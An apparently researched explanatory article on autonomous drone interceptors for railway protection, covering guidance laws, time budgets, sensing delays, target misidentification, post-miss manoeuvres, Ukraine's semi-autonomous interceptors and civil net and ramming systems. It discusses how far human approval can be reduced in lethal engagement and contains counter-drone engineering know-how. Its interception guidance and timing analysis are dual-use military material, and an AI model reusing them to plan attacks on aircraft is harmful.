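A single camera measures direction well and distance badly. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous 3D Moving Target Encirclement and Interception with Range Measurement*, propose the reverse. Two guardian drones measure only their distances to the target, for example from the loudness of its sound. One distance places the target somewhere on a sphere around the guardian, and two place it on the circle where the spheres cross. If the guardians are D metres apart and measure distances d₁ and d₂, then:

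radius of the circle = √(d₁² − [(d₁² − d₂² + D²) / 2D]²)

If the guardians are 10 metres apart and the target is 13 metres from each, the circle of possible positions has a radius of 12 metres. If they are on opposite sides of the target, each 5 metres from it, only one position is possible. The guardians therefore try to stay on opposite sides, circling and bobbing up and down so that each new pair of distances adds information. They need many measurements because small errors can greatly affect the result. If they measure both distances as 5.1 metres instead of 5, the single point becomes a circle with a radius of about 1 metre.

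The guardians circle the vehicle they are protecting until a hostile drone enters a warning zone, then circle the drone instead. If the drone comes closer, they tighten the circle until they collide with it. In simulation, the error in the drone's estimated position fell to about 0.05 metres once the guardians were circling the drone.

The real demonstration was much less demanding, lasting about 50 seconds and using small Tello drones with the computers on the ground. The software inferred distances by matching camera images from the drones, apparently including the hostile one, to a shared map. A real attacker would not provide its images, so the demonstration tested the flight pattern but not a distance sensor. Guardians also have to fly faster than a moving target to circle it, so most small quadcopters could not circle a Shahed-type drone.

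### Pursuit and proportional navigation

An interceptor that flies forward needs a rule for where to aim. Under pure pursuit, it always points at the target's current position. As the target crosses in front of it, the interceptor keeps turning and usually ends up chasing from behind.

Proportional navigation steers towards the point where the two will meet. The line of sight is the straight line from the interceptor to the target. If this line keeps the same direction while it gets shorter, the two are on a collision course. Whenever the line turns, the interceptor accelerates sideways to stop it turning:

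a = N × Vc × λ̇

- a is the sideways acceleration, in metres per second squared.
- N is the navigation constant, a number without a unit that is usually between 3 and 5.
- Vc is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks, in metres per second.
- λ̇ ("lambda dot") is the rate of turn of the line of sight, in radians per second.

If N is 3, the closing speed is 100 metres per second and the line of sight turns by 1 degree (0.0175 radians) a second, the interceptor should accelerate sideways at 5.2 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. If the line of sight stops turning, the commanded acceleration falls to zero.

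The rule can be very accurate when the target's position is known. In a flight test reported in *Acceleration-Based Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs for Guidance Applications* (2026), an aircraft used it to fly to a virtual point 600 metres away and missed by 0.58 metres. The point was stationary, and the aircraft didn't have to find it with a camera.

*Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception* (Pliska, Vrba and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for steering an interceptor with a hanging net, using 500 simulations on 100 target paths. The paper's own fast-response rule adds a pull towards the target that grows with distance, so the interceptor starts moving sooner.

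| Rule | Paths with at least one attempt | Average time to first attempt | Average distance from the net's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 72% | 32.2 s | 1.19 m |
| A standard form of proportional navigation | 95% | 19.7 s | 0.17 m |
| Fast-response version | 100% | 5.9 s | 0.16 m |

These simulations gave the interceptor the target's exact position. When the team added a simulated laser scanner and its detection software, the fast-response version's average error rose to 0.73 metres, even though the target flew less aggressively. Sensing probably caused most of that error.

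Proportional navigation also has a weakness when the camera is fixed to the aircraft, because the course that leads to a collision may point the camera away from the target. A missile's seeker can swivel to follow it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) compared both rules with a neural network that learned to fly an interceptor by trial and error in simulation. Pure pursuit did best against a fast target flying straight away from the interceptor, succeeding in 91.8% of runs at a target speed of 20 metres per second, compared with 70.2% for the neural network. In a separate test of different approach angles, pure pursuit succeeded in only 34.0% of head-on runs, compared with 57.6% for the neural network. An interceptor based at a railway would usually meet its target head-on or at an angle.

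SCOUT keeps the target in the middle of the image without turning. This holds the line of sight in roughly one direction, as proportional navigation does, although SCOUT uses neither rule. The two drones will meet if the target flies towards SCOUT, but SCOUT does not close the distance itself and cannot chase a target that flies around it.

### The time budget

Suppose a ground sensor detects a drone 2 km from the railway, flying straight towards it. Suppose also that confirming the detection takes 5 seconds, human approval takes 10 and launch takes 5, for a total of 20 seconds. The interceptor then flies straight at the drone at 30 metres per second, the speed that Uncrewed Systems' *Robotican's Goshawk* gives for a 21 kg interceptor with six rotors.

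| Speed of the drone | Time to cover 2 km | Time left at launch | Distance from the railway when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (camera drone) | 100 s | 80 s | 960 m |
| 51 m/s (propeller Shahed-type drone) | 39 s | 19 s | 360 m |
| 153 m/s (jet Shahed-type drone) | 13 s | None | Jet arrives before launch |

The interceptor needs 32 seconds of flight to meet the camera drone and 12 to meet the propeller drone. It should reach both, though with only about 7 seconds to spare for the propeller drone, but the jet reaches the railway before the person has finished deciding.

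A railway could save time by launching on the first alarm and asking for approval while the interceptor is in the air. The 15 seconds for confirmation and approval would then overlap with the 5-second launch and the flight. The interceptor would meet the propeller drone about 650 metres from the railway, 27 seconds after detection and 12 seconds after approval. The interceptor could meet the jet after 12 seconds, about 200 metres from the railway, but approval would come 3 seconds too late. For the jet, someone would have to approve faster, the sensor would have to detect it further away, or the interceptor would have to strike without approval.

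An early launch is easier to reverse than a collision, but it puts a heavy aircraft in the air near trains. In peacetime most of these flights would be responses to false alarms, so the case for launching early is much stronger during an attack.

### What a tenth of a second costs

Delays also matter once the interceptor is flying. If it and the target approach each other at 100 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds means that they have moved 10 metres closer by the time the interceptor reacts:

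100 m/s × 0.1 s = 10 m

SCOUT's image processing takes 20.8 milliseconds on average, during which the gap to the target shrinks by 2.1 metres at that closing speed. Before the team optimised the software, processing took 44.5 milliseconds, in which the gap would shrink by 4.5 metres. These times don't include how long the camera takes to deliver the image or the motors take to respond.

In a head-on approach, most of the 10 metres lies along the line between the two aircraft, so it mainly affects when they meet. That timing matters for firing a net or setting off an explosive. Sideways errors cause a miss, and the interceptor's own rotation can make them large. An interceptor turning at 90 degrees a second turns 9 degrees in a tenth of a second. Software that combines the old image with the interceptor's new orientation would place a target 100 metres away about 16 metres to one side of its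 true position.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ISB-NMPC*, correct for this in a quadcopter interceptor built at Beihang University in Beijing. Their software records when the camera took each image and the aircraft's orientation at that moment. It works out the target's direction at that time, then predicts forward to the present.

Predicting the target's position works well for short, known delays. A target that suddenly accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared is only 5 centimetres from its predicted position after 0.1 seconds, but 1.25 metres away after 0.5 seconds. Losing sight of the target for a while is therefore a bigger problem than a steady processing delay.

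### Losing the target

Onboard cameras usually take over only near the end of the flight. Hong and colleagues' interceptor detected a 30 cm target from about 150 metres, and *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports outdoor interceptions at up to 138 metres. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, a 150-metre gap closes in 1.5 seconds. Until the camera takes over, a ground radar has to guide the interceptor, and according to van Hamersveld and colleagues, the radar's estimate of the target's position is typically off by a few hundred metres. The interceptor may therefore have to search for the target when it arrives.

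A quadcopter can also lose the target through its own movement, because it tilts to accelerate and a fixed camera tilts with it. In 30 simulations by Hong and colleagues, the controller that closed in fastest kept the target in view only 59% of the time and succeeded in two runs. Their controller, which approached more slowly when the target neared the edge of the image, kept the target in view 99% of the time and succeeded in 26 runs. Its four failures coincided with sudden sideways moves by the target. The simulations supplied the target's true position, so they did not test how well the camera would find it.

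Trees and buildings make the target harder to detect even when it is in the image. In test flights by van Hamersveld and colleagues, the detector performed worst when the interceptor approached from behind, where the target looks very thin, and the background was cluttered. A drone flying low along a railway would often have trees, masts or a station behind it. Getting closer does not always help, since Yousuf and colleagues found that motion blur and rapid changes in apparent size reduced the detector's confidence at close range.

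SCOUT stops if it loses its target for half a second, while Pliska and colleagues' interceptor rotates on the spot to look for it. The fixed-wing interceptor cannot hover, so it continues towards the target's predicted position. In one test it detected nothing for 1.7 seconds, then found a target again and completed the interception. At 51 metres per second, a drone covers 87 metres in that time, so the prediction is useful only if the drone keeps flying roughly straight.

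### Following the wrong object

Flying on a predicted position is more dangerous when the interceptor is following the wrong object. In van Hamersveld and colleagues' first flight against a real aircraft, the detector picked up a bird or another aircraft instead. The people on the ground, who had to confirm the detection on the camera feed before switching on the automatic controller, also mistook the object for the target. The interceptor chased it and kept flying normally even after 3.7 seconds without a detection. Its training had included gaps in detection but no birds, clouds or other false targets.

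This is only one flight, but it shows that human approval adds little protection if the person sees only the image that caused the software's error. A second source, such as a radar position or a list of authorised flights, would be more likely to reveal the error.

An interceptor can also start with the right target and switch to another. SCOUT's jump filter is meant to prevent this, but it accepts a box far from the previous one if its score is higher than any in the last ten frames. A railway's own inspection drone, flying closer to the camera than the attacker, could easily produce such a score. The filter also works less well at close range, because the permitted jump grows with the size of the box. Once SCOUT has cleared a lost target from memory, it can start following the next drone it detects without checking that it is the same one.

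If a person approved an attack on the first object, that approval should not carry over to the second. The interceptor should cancel the approval after any long gap or large jump in the track and request a new one. Against a propeller drone there will often be no time for this, in which case the interceptor should break off the attack.

### What to do after a miss

Pliska and colleagues point out that proportional navigation can fail after a miss. If the interceptor passes the target and the two fly directly away from each other, the line of sight hardly turns, so the commanded acceleration is close to zero and the interceptor keeps flying the wrong way. Missile designers can mostly ignore this because a missile rarely gets a second attempt. The fast-response rule turns the interceptor back, and in simulation it averaged 24 successful interceptions per 100-second run.

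The targets in those runs flew at no more than 8 metres per second. A second attempt is much harder against a Shahed-type drone flying at 51 metres per second. An interceptor that flies at 30 metres per second can never catch up with it. A faster one, at the 80 metres per second (288 km/h) that MARSS lists, would take about 8 seconds to turn round at three times the acceleration of gravity and another 15 seconds to catch up, by which time the drone would have flown almost 1.2 km from the point of the miss. Even if this interceptor had launched on the first alarm, it would have met the drone only about 1.1 km from the railway, so the second attempt would come too late. Sending a second interceptor a few seconds behind the first avoids the turn.

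Turning back also takes space. The radius of a turn is the speed squared divided by the sideways acceleration, so the same turn would be more than 400 metres wide and could easily carry the interceptor across the railway. When the neural network flew the fixed-wing interceptor through a virtual target, the aircraft turned back aggressively because nothing in its software ended the attack. This is harmless over a field, but beside a railway in use the interceptor needs a definite instruction for what to do after passing its target.

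| Action | When it makes sense | Main danger beside a railway |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The same target is in view, the interceptor is fast enough, and the path stays clear of trains and people | It may cross the line or attack a different object |
| Climb away | After most misses and lost targets | It needs enough battery and working controls |
| Land | The battery is low or a fault is developing, and a prepared site is in reach | An unexploded charge may end up near people |
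| Cut the motors | The interceptor is out of control or about to hit people or a train | It keeps moving forward as it falls |

Climbing away is probably the best default. Trains, platforms and the overhead line are all close to the ground, so a climb quickly reduces the danger from all of them. The interceptor can then fly to a holding point away from the railway and wait for a new order. SCOUT hovers when it loses its target, and Hong and colleagues' interceptor hovers when a computing failure persists, but hovering is safe only if the aircraft has stopped somewhere clear. A fixed-wing interceptor has to circle instead.

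An interceptor with a net is better suited to landing than one with a warhead, which needs a way to make its charge safe before it lands and a landing site that the public can't reach.

Cutting the motors should be the last resort. Ignoring air resistance, an interceptor flying at 30 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground, would take 3.2 seconds to fall and travel about 96 metres forward. An interceptor meant to drop into an empty field could therefore land on the rails, with consequences that depend on its weight and what it hits.

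The interceptor must be able to choose among these actions without a radio link, because jamming, including the railway's own, may cut it off from its operator. In van Hamersveld and colleagues' three successful flights against a real aircraft, both pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. They had time because the aircraft were fairly slow. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the last 50 metres take half a second, which is too short for anyone to step in reliably.

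Yousuf and colleagues want to add a software boundary that the interceptor cannot cross, and they say any outdoor version must have a way to protect bystanders. A fixed boundary would not be enough beside a railway. A train at 160 km/h moves 44 metres every second, so a path that was clear at launch may have a train under it 20 seconds later. The railway would need to send train positions to the interceptor throughout the flight, and the interceptor should climb away if the updates stop.

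## Ukraine's automated interceptors: what people still decide

On 8 June 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an interceptor drone that automates about 95% of an interception. A person still chooses the target and orders the attack. The Kyiv start-up MaXon Systems developed the interceptor with support from Brave1, a government defence technology programme. It has shot down several Shahed-type drones in combat trials in the Kharkiv region, whereas SCOUT has only flown indoors.

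### What the 95% counts

Dnes.bg's *Само 3500 долара* relays an interview in which MaXon's chief executive, Oleksii Solntsev, explained how the system works:

1. The operator presses a button. The interceptor takes off, climbs to a preset height and waits.
2. The operator picks a target on a screen that shows radar data, then presses Start.
3. The interceptor flies towards the target on autopilot, using beacons and onboard sensors instead of satellite navigation. The operator can set its speed and how it approaches.
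4. Near the target, software from a Dutch company finds the Shahed-type drone, follows it and steers the interceptor into the strike.

The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. A person therefore approves the attack at the start and supervises it afterwards for as long as the radio link works. But the operator approves a radar track before the interceptor's own sensors have found the target, and the software then makes the closer identification alone.

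Accounts differ on what the 95% figure measures. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* applies it to the interception cycle, from launch to the destruction of the drone. Dnes.bg reports that 90 to 95% of interceptions in the trial were autonomous, with pilots making only minor corrections. Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny* also mentions operators correcting the route in some cases. Even a 90% share of interceptions would require at least ten of them, and Solntsev spoke only of several confirmed successes. There may have been more attempts than successes, but the 95% is probably a loose description of the process.

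The figure mainly covers the last of the five steps from detection to response. It leaves out everything before launch, including the radar detection and the judgement that the object is hostile. It is also not a success rate on either reading.

Measuring the human part as a percentage of the process can also understate its importance. The interceptor has a range of 30 km and chases targets at 200 to 250 km/h, so a flight to the edge of its range takes about eight minutes. Choosing what the interceptor will attack could take an operator ten seconds, or 2% of that time.

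### LITAVR's two buttons

In July 2026 the Ukrainian company F-Drones presented LITAVR, which it calls the first fully autonomous multi-rotor interceptor. 24 Kanal noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim. The operator still presses two buttons, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *F-drones showed the operation of the world's first 100% autonomous copter drone-interceptor*. "Start" launches the interceptor, which flies to the target using radar coordinates. It slows down a few hundred metres from the target and follows it until the operator presses "Intercept".

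A person therefore approves the target, and the "100%" refers only to the flying. F-Drones does not explain who chooses the target when the radar shows several, though presumably the operator does before pressing Start. LITAVR destroyed a target in a field test, but its combat tests had not yet taken place.

A third interceptor, SkyFall's P1-Sun, leaves more of the flying to a pilot. Maria Varenikova watched a demonstration for a New York Times article, which Low (2026) reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*.

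| | MaXon | LITAVR | P1-Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight towards the target | Automatic | Automatic | Pilot flies until the target's shape is clear, then hands over |
| Last order a person gives | Attack this target, before the approach | Strike, from a few hundred metres | Strike, at close range |
| What the person has to go on | Radar data | Live display of both aircraft and their paths | Camera picture |

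LITAVR, which its maker calls 100% autonomous, needs a person's approval at a later stage than MaXon's interceptor, which is 95% automated. Late approval is usually better informed, but it requires a working radio link at the end of the flight, which for LITAVR can be 65 km from the launch site. MaXon's interceptor already has its order by then, so jamming would prevent the operator from cancelling the attack but would not necessarily stop the interceptor.

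Late approval also works only against drones slow enough for the interceptor to follow while a person looks at the target. In June the ministry gave LITAVR's top speed as 350 km/h, according to 24 Kanal. It could follow a propeller drone at 180 km/h, though the drone would fly another 500 metres for every ten seconds the person took to decide. A jet drone at 600 km/h would outrun it, and if the two met head-on, they would close the last 300 metres in 1.1 seconds.

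### Civilian teams at ports and on the railway

Some of the people who give these orders are civilians. In March 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Oleksii Kuleba said that the first civilian teams had started shooting down drones at ports and Ukrainian Railways sites, RBC-Ukraine reported. The teams belong to territorial volunteer formations, which are local defence groups. In June 2025 the government approved using such groups against drones, according to Censor.net. Volunteers must be trained and not liable for mobilisation. They may use drones, crewed aircraft, small arms, jammers and artificial intelligence.

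Kuleba said the teams work with the military. The reports of his interview do not give the number of railway teams, their locations or what they have shot down, so it is impossible to tell how much protection the teams provide.

More is public about a separate scheme for companies, which the government set up in November 2025. Transport, energy, communications and water companies can join, according to ArmyInform's *Critical infrastructure enterprises will be able to join the state air defense* (2025). Their air defence groups consist of their own employees. By the end of March, the first group had shot down several drones in the Kharkiv region, including Shahed-type drones and Zala reconnaissance drones, according to Reuters' *Air defence units of Ukrainian companies start intercepting drones, minister says*. Fedorov did not name the companies.

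The Air Force keeps close control of private air-defence groups. ZAXID.NET's *Групи приватної ППО збили вже 60 повітряних цілей ворога* (2026) reports that the regional air command sets each group's area, its members and the weapons it needs. Staff must pass a security check and a training course, which the company pays for. The command also chooses targets to suit each group's weapons. For example, a group with interceptor drones may attack Shahed-type drones but not missiles.

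This is a sensible division of work for a railway. An air command can compare an object with military flights across the whole region, which a team at a station cannot do. But the command probably can't tell whether a train is about to pass under the interception. The local team should be able to refuse or delay an attack when a train is approaching, even if the command is certain that the drone is hostile.

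Interfax-Ukraine reported that by mid-October almost 100 companies had joined and about 50 groups had formed, but only six companies had groups on combat duty. These groups had destroyed more than 60 aerial targets by then and almost 90 by mid-November, according to LB.ua. Ukraine's defences as a whole destroyed about 90 Shahed-type drones every 14 hours in October. But the groups guard only a few sites, and a fair assessment would also need to count the drones that got past them.

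The groups use both interceptor drones and automated turrets with heavy machine guns. LB.ua reports that the turrets had shot down about 60 drones by 29 October. That would be nearly all of the groups' interceptions up to then, so these results provide little evidence of how well the interceptor drones work.

### How many drones get through

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). That left 1,614, or about 52 a day. The table also includes the military's figures for one week in November, from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and Owl Insight's unofficial count of night attacks, from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

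| Period | What the count includes | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | Shahed-type drones | 6,473 | 4,859 (75%) | 1,614 |
| 22–28 November | All long-range drones and decoys | About 1,900 | About 1,600 (83%) | About 325 |
| 22–28 November | Jet drones only | 1,126 | 871 (77%) | 255 |
| November, nights only | All long-range drones | 6,421 | 5,284 (82%) | 1,137 |

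The November figure of 83% includes decoys and drones stopped by jamming, so the rise from 75% does not prove that the defences improved. The figures for jets are easier to compare. Ukraine destroyed 66% of jets in October and 77% in the last full week of November. This may be real progress, or that week may have been unusually good.

Most of the drones that get through are jets. For the November week, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counted 255 jets and only about 70 drones of other types. The armed forces did not publish separate totals for October, but their percentages allow an estimate. If a share *x* of the drones were jets, then:

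66% × x + 89% × (1 − x) = 75%

x = (89 − 75) / (89 − 66) = 61%

That makes about 3,900 jets. Ukraine failed to destroy about 1,300 of them, roughly four-fifths of the 1,614. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia had launched only about 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July.

A drone that Ukraine did not destroy may have crashed or missed its target. The totals also combine the results of aircraft, missiles, guns, jammers and interceptor drones, so they don't show how much automation helps. SkyFall told Varenikova in June that its interceptors had made thousands of interceptions, including dozens of strikes since November with the help of artificial intelligence. Pilots had therefore flown nearly all of SkyFall's successful interceptions without it.

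### Why Ukraine wants more automation

Jet drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026). Higher speed explains only part of the drop. A propeller drone at 180 km/h covers 3 km in a minute, and a jet at 600 km/h covers the same distance in 18 seconds. A crew with only six seconds must also have noticed the jet later, when it was 1 km away.

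Six seconds is therefore a bad case for gun crews on the ground. If a radar detects the same jet 30 km away, an operator has three minutes. Wider radar coverage could gain far more time than removing the person from the decision. For now, MaXon's interceptor is limited more by its speed than by slow approval, because it flies at no more than 300 km/h and the company is still working on an upgrade for jets.

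The shortage of pilots is a better argument for automating the flight. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough skilled pilots. A pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time, so if each flight takes eight minutes, they can fly at most seven an hour. MaXon also found that manually flown interceptors did much worse in bad weather. With MaXon's system, one crew can run several interceptors at once and divide the targets among them.

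Jamming is another reason to automate the flying. A pilot who steers by live video needs a good link for the whole flight, whereas a person who only gives orders needs one for a moment. Neither of these problems is a reason to let software choose the target.

Human approval is harder to maintain during mass attacks. SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when a radar detects an attack. DroneXL (2026) raises the question of whether people could still approve each interception on a night with 2,000 drones. They could if the drones were spread over the whole night, because at 30 seconds per drone, 20 operators would need 50 minutes each. Approval becomes difficult when many drones reach one place together. If ten arrive within a minute, a single operator who has to approve every interception has six seconds for each.

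### Judgement or consent

Officials at SkyFall and other companies told Varenikova that a person must confirm each strike. She describes this as an ethical limit rather than a technical one, but notes that software still cannot reliably tell friend from enemy. Years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

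One reason to require human approval is that somebody should be accountable for the decision. But an operator who has six seconds and one picture to go on may be blamed for a mistake they had no fair chance to prevent. By comparison, a train driver gets nine seconds to respond to a routine ETCS prompt to brake.

Whether six seconds is enough depends on what the operator can do in that time. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, ten of which are friendly aircraft.

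| Who decides | Friendly aircraft attacked | Hostile drones spared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 0 |
| A person with enough time, who rejects 80% of friendly aircraft and 5% of hostile drones | 2 | About 50 |
| A person with six seconds, who rejects 20% and 5% | 8 | About 50 |

A person with enough time saves eight friendly aircraft but also spares about 50 hostile drones. This check is worthwhile if attacking a friendly aircraft is more than about six times as bad as sparing a hostile drone. A hurried person saves only two friendly aircraft, so attacking one would have to be 25 times as bad for the check to be worthwhile. Even the hurried check is probably worth having if the friendly aircraft is a helicopter with a crew, but neither check is worth having if it is another interceptor that costs $1,000.

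If an operator rejects friendly and hostile targets equally often, the approval step involves no judgement and only adds delay. An air force can test for this by mixing recordings of friendly aircraft into an exercise and timing the operators' responses. Until somebody publishes such a test, it is reasonable to assume that an operator with six seconds to decide mostly approves what the software proposes, unless the operator has already watched the object for several minutes and needs the six seconds only to give the order.

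Removing the person also carries a risk, because many interceptors can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 interceptors each have a 1% chance of attacking a friendly aircraft. On average, one will do so, whether or not their errors are linked. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more such attacks is below one in ten million. If all 100 run the same software and always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all of them attack friendly aircraft.

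Real interceptors would fall somewhere in between, but they have a lot in common. Dozens of Ukrainian companies train their software on recorded interceptions, according to Brave1, so products from different makers may share the same gaps. DroneXL also reports that Russia has fitted drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind thermal cameras. These spotlights could defeat many types of interceptor approaching from behind.

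Individual approvals protect against this only if the operators have independent information. For very fast attacks, it would be better to make the important decisions before the raid. The air command could define a zone and a period in which no friendly aircraft will fly, and the railway could confirm that no train will be underneath. Software could then engage fast drones inside the zone, with a supervisor able to stop all the interceptors at once. People would have minutes to check those decisions. Outside the zone, each interception would still need approval.

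### A sky without airliners

Such a zone is much easier to arrange in Ukraine than in a country at peace, because the war has closed Ukraine's skies to civilian flights. *First Russia closed Ukraine’s skies* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how this is also why the railway carries so many of the country's travellers. A propeller drone at 180 km/h flies at about the speed of a light aircraft. An unknown object at that speed on a German radar would usually be a light aircraft with people in it, a possibility that operators in Ukraine can almost rule out.

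People still have to identify friendly aircraft. Russia's defence ministry claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, according to Owl Insight. Even if the true number were half that, Ukraine would have launched more drones than the 6,421 that Russia sent in its night attacks. Many of the Ukrainian drones may take off close to the border, and most should be flying towards Russia. But interceptors and crewed aircraft are also in the air, hunting Russian drones. The Air Force can tell these apart from Russian drones only if it knows where its own aircraft are, so a missing flight plan could be as dangerous as a software error.

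Results from Ukraine are a poor guide to how safely the same interceptor would choose targets elsewhere. SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, which presumably show very few light aircraft, police helicopters or inspection drones. A railway outside Ukraine would need to test the interceptor on all three, giving its operators only the few seconds they would have to approve an interception during an attack.

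## Nets and ramming over people and working lines

Ukraine's interceptors destroy Shahed-type drones and let the wreckage fall wherever the collision happens. That is usually acceptable over a field in wartime, but over a busy station in peacetime the falling wreckage could easily do more harm than the drone would have. Civil designs therefore differ mainly in how they handle the target after stopping it.

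### Carrying the drone away

The A1-Falke, from the German company Argus Interception, catches a drone in a net and carries it away. Co-founder Sven Steingräber explained how it works in the company's *Abwehr von Drohnen ohne Kollateralschäden*. A ground system detects the drone, and an operator selects it on a screen. The interceptor flies to the target by itself and can follow it to gather information about its purpose or pilot. Once the operator gives permission, the interceptor moves into position, fires the net and carries the drone to a set place.

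tagesschau's *Wie Spionagedrohnen abgewehrt werden könnten* adds some detail from a demonstration. The interceptor used radar, a laser scanner and a camera to follow a smaller drone. After one mouse click it closed to within a few metres and used compressed air to fire a net measuring 4 by 4 metres. The target's rotors stopped at once, and it dropped into the net hanging below the interceptor. Steingräber says that a person always has the final say over firing. But in both accounts that decision comes before the interceptor has taken up its final position, so the software picks the exact moment, and with it the exact place.

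Journalists have seen the net catch drones. *Catching the unknown* (Urbancik, 2026) describes another successful capture near Hamburg in May 2026. But Argus arranged both demonstrations, and a handful of successes can't support the success rate of more than 95% given in CZ Defence's *Drone hunters from Hamburg*. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, Argus would need 59 successful captures in a row. In CargoForwarder's *Argus catches drones* (2026), the company's managers said the system had proven itself in use but would not say where.

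It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to one shot or a whole flight. Urbancik reports that the interceptor carries two nets, while CZ Defence reports three. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, a 95% success rate per flight requires only 78% per shot with two nets, or 63% with three. The difference matters over a railway because nets that miss may fall on people or tracks.

German authorities are buying the system anyway. hartpunkt's *Netzwerferdrohnensysteme* (2026) put the armed forces' planned contract at more than €1.1 billion over seven years. A week later, Argus announced that it had signed a framework contract, according to CPM Defence Network's *ARGUS Interception unterzeichnet Rahmenvertrag mit der Bundeswehr zur Drohnenabwehr* (2026). Volksstimme's *Bundespolizei setzt auf Abfangdrohnen aus Niedersachsen* reports that the Federal Police are also adopting the interceptor.

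The A1-Falke weighs 25 kg, which limits what it can catch. If it is hovering when a drone flies into its net, both end up moving at:

shared speed = target's speed × target's mass / (target's mass + interceptor's mass)

A 5 kg drone at 100 km/h, the highest target speed that tagesschau gives, would drag the interceptor along at 17 km/h. A 25 kg drone at 200 km/h would jerk it to 100 km/h. Gerd Scholl, who led the university project behind the design, told Hamburg Business that in such cases the interceptor unhooks the net before firing, and the netted drone falls to the ground short of its target, perhaps under a braking parachute (*"Falcon" now a product after project phase ends*, 2025). A system built to carry drones away will therefore drop the heaviest and fastest ones, which are the most dangerous to drop.

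### Parachutes and racing drones

Iron Drone avoids the weight problem because it does not carry the drone it catches. According to the product description *Iron Drone*, the interceptor launches when a separate detection system reports a suspicious drone, flies towards it under radar guidance, locks on with a camera and catches it in a net that descends by parachute. Euro Security's *Using nets and parachutes to combat suspicious flying objects* (2025) gives the seller's figures of 4 kg for weight, 180 km/h for top speed and up to 2,500 metres for the protected radius. It also describes the system as completely autonomous, although an operator receives live video and could presumably approve the capture.

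The public evidence for Iron Drone comes from its owner, Ondas. Unmanned Airspace's *Ondas’ Iron Drone Raider selected to protect European civil infrastructure* mentions a deployment at a major European airport, and a repeat order from the same customer suggests satisfaction with the system. Unmanned Airspace also reports Ondas's claim that government trials in Europe and Asia ended with excellent evaluations, but without the numbers of attempts, catches and misses, these evaluations are of little use to a railway.

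SPRIND, a German government agency that funds risky inventions, has tested other designs more openly, in a contest for autonomous systems that stop small drones without destroying them. According to its *Anti-Drone Response*, SPRIND ended the contest after live demonstrations in September 2025 because too few teams had reached their milestones. *Anti-Drone Response 2.0*, which announced a second contest for 2026, concluded that no team had a system that reacted consistently and reproducibly. Systems in the second contest must cope with drones that weigh up to 25 kg and fly at up to 200 km/h.

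One entrant is NoctuaNet2, from the Vienna university TU Wien. Its ground station tracks an intruder with radar and several kinds of camera and predicts its path. Fast interceptors, whose software draws on the team's experience of drone racing, then entangle the intruder in a light net and bring it down for recovery. According to TU Wien's *Successful first demo* (2026), the team flew several autonomous interception manoeuvres in strong wind and rain in June, and the jury advanced the team to the next stage. TU Wien Informatics' *NoctuaNet2 secures €200,000 and advances in Anti-Drone Response Challenge* (2026) says the team still wants to improve detection at medium and long range. It does not give the number of drones caught, and some of the manoeuvres may not have ended in a catch.

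An eight-rotor interceptor from Eagle.One, a Czech rival, caught three drones of different sizes and speeds one after another, landing only for a fresh net, according to Euro.cz's *Český lovec dronů míří do finále evropské soutěže*. This result is better evidence than a company demonstration because it came from an outside contest, but three catches in three attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

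### Ramming

Ramming needs no net and no lifting power. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports in *Reliable drone defence* that an autonomous interceptor stopped an intruder by flying into it at DLR's test site in Cochstedt. DLR gives no speeds or weights, and does not describe what happened to the pieces or what role a person played. According to CBS News' *82nd Airborne soldiers train on drone-countering maneuvers used in Ukraine*, the US Army's Bumblebee V2 works in a similar way, but a pilot approves the target before software guides the interceptor towards it. The Army intends it for drones smaller than the Shahed, which weighs an estimated 400 pounds (about 180 kg).

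Interceptors don't reliably hit their targets. At a NATO range in Latvia in May, one maker's interceptor hit its target, missed on the second attempt and hit again on the third, while another company's target came back unharmed from the first attempt, according to Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone journey* (2026). A hit usually destroys the interceptor too. The Ukrainian company WinFly said in *WinFly unveils Spider* that its pilots lost an interceptor with every success, so they began fitting net guns themselves. The ready-made version fires a 3 by 3 metre net for about 1,100 hryvnias (roughly $25) a shot, and the interceptor flies home. The entangled target falls and may still injure people below.

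| Design | What happens to the target | Target it suits | Best public evidence | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-Falke | The interceptor carries it away | Small drones, up to 100 km/h | Captures in front of journalists | Selects the target and permits the net |
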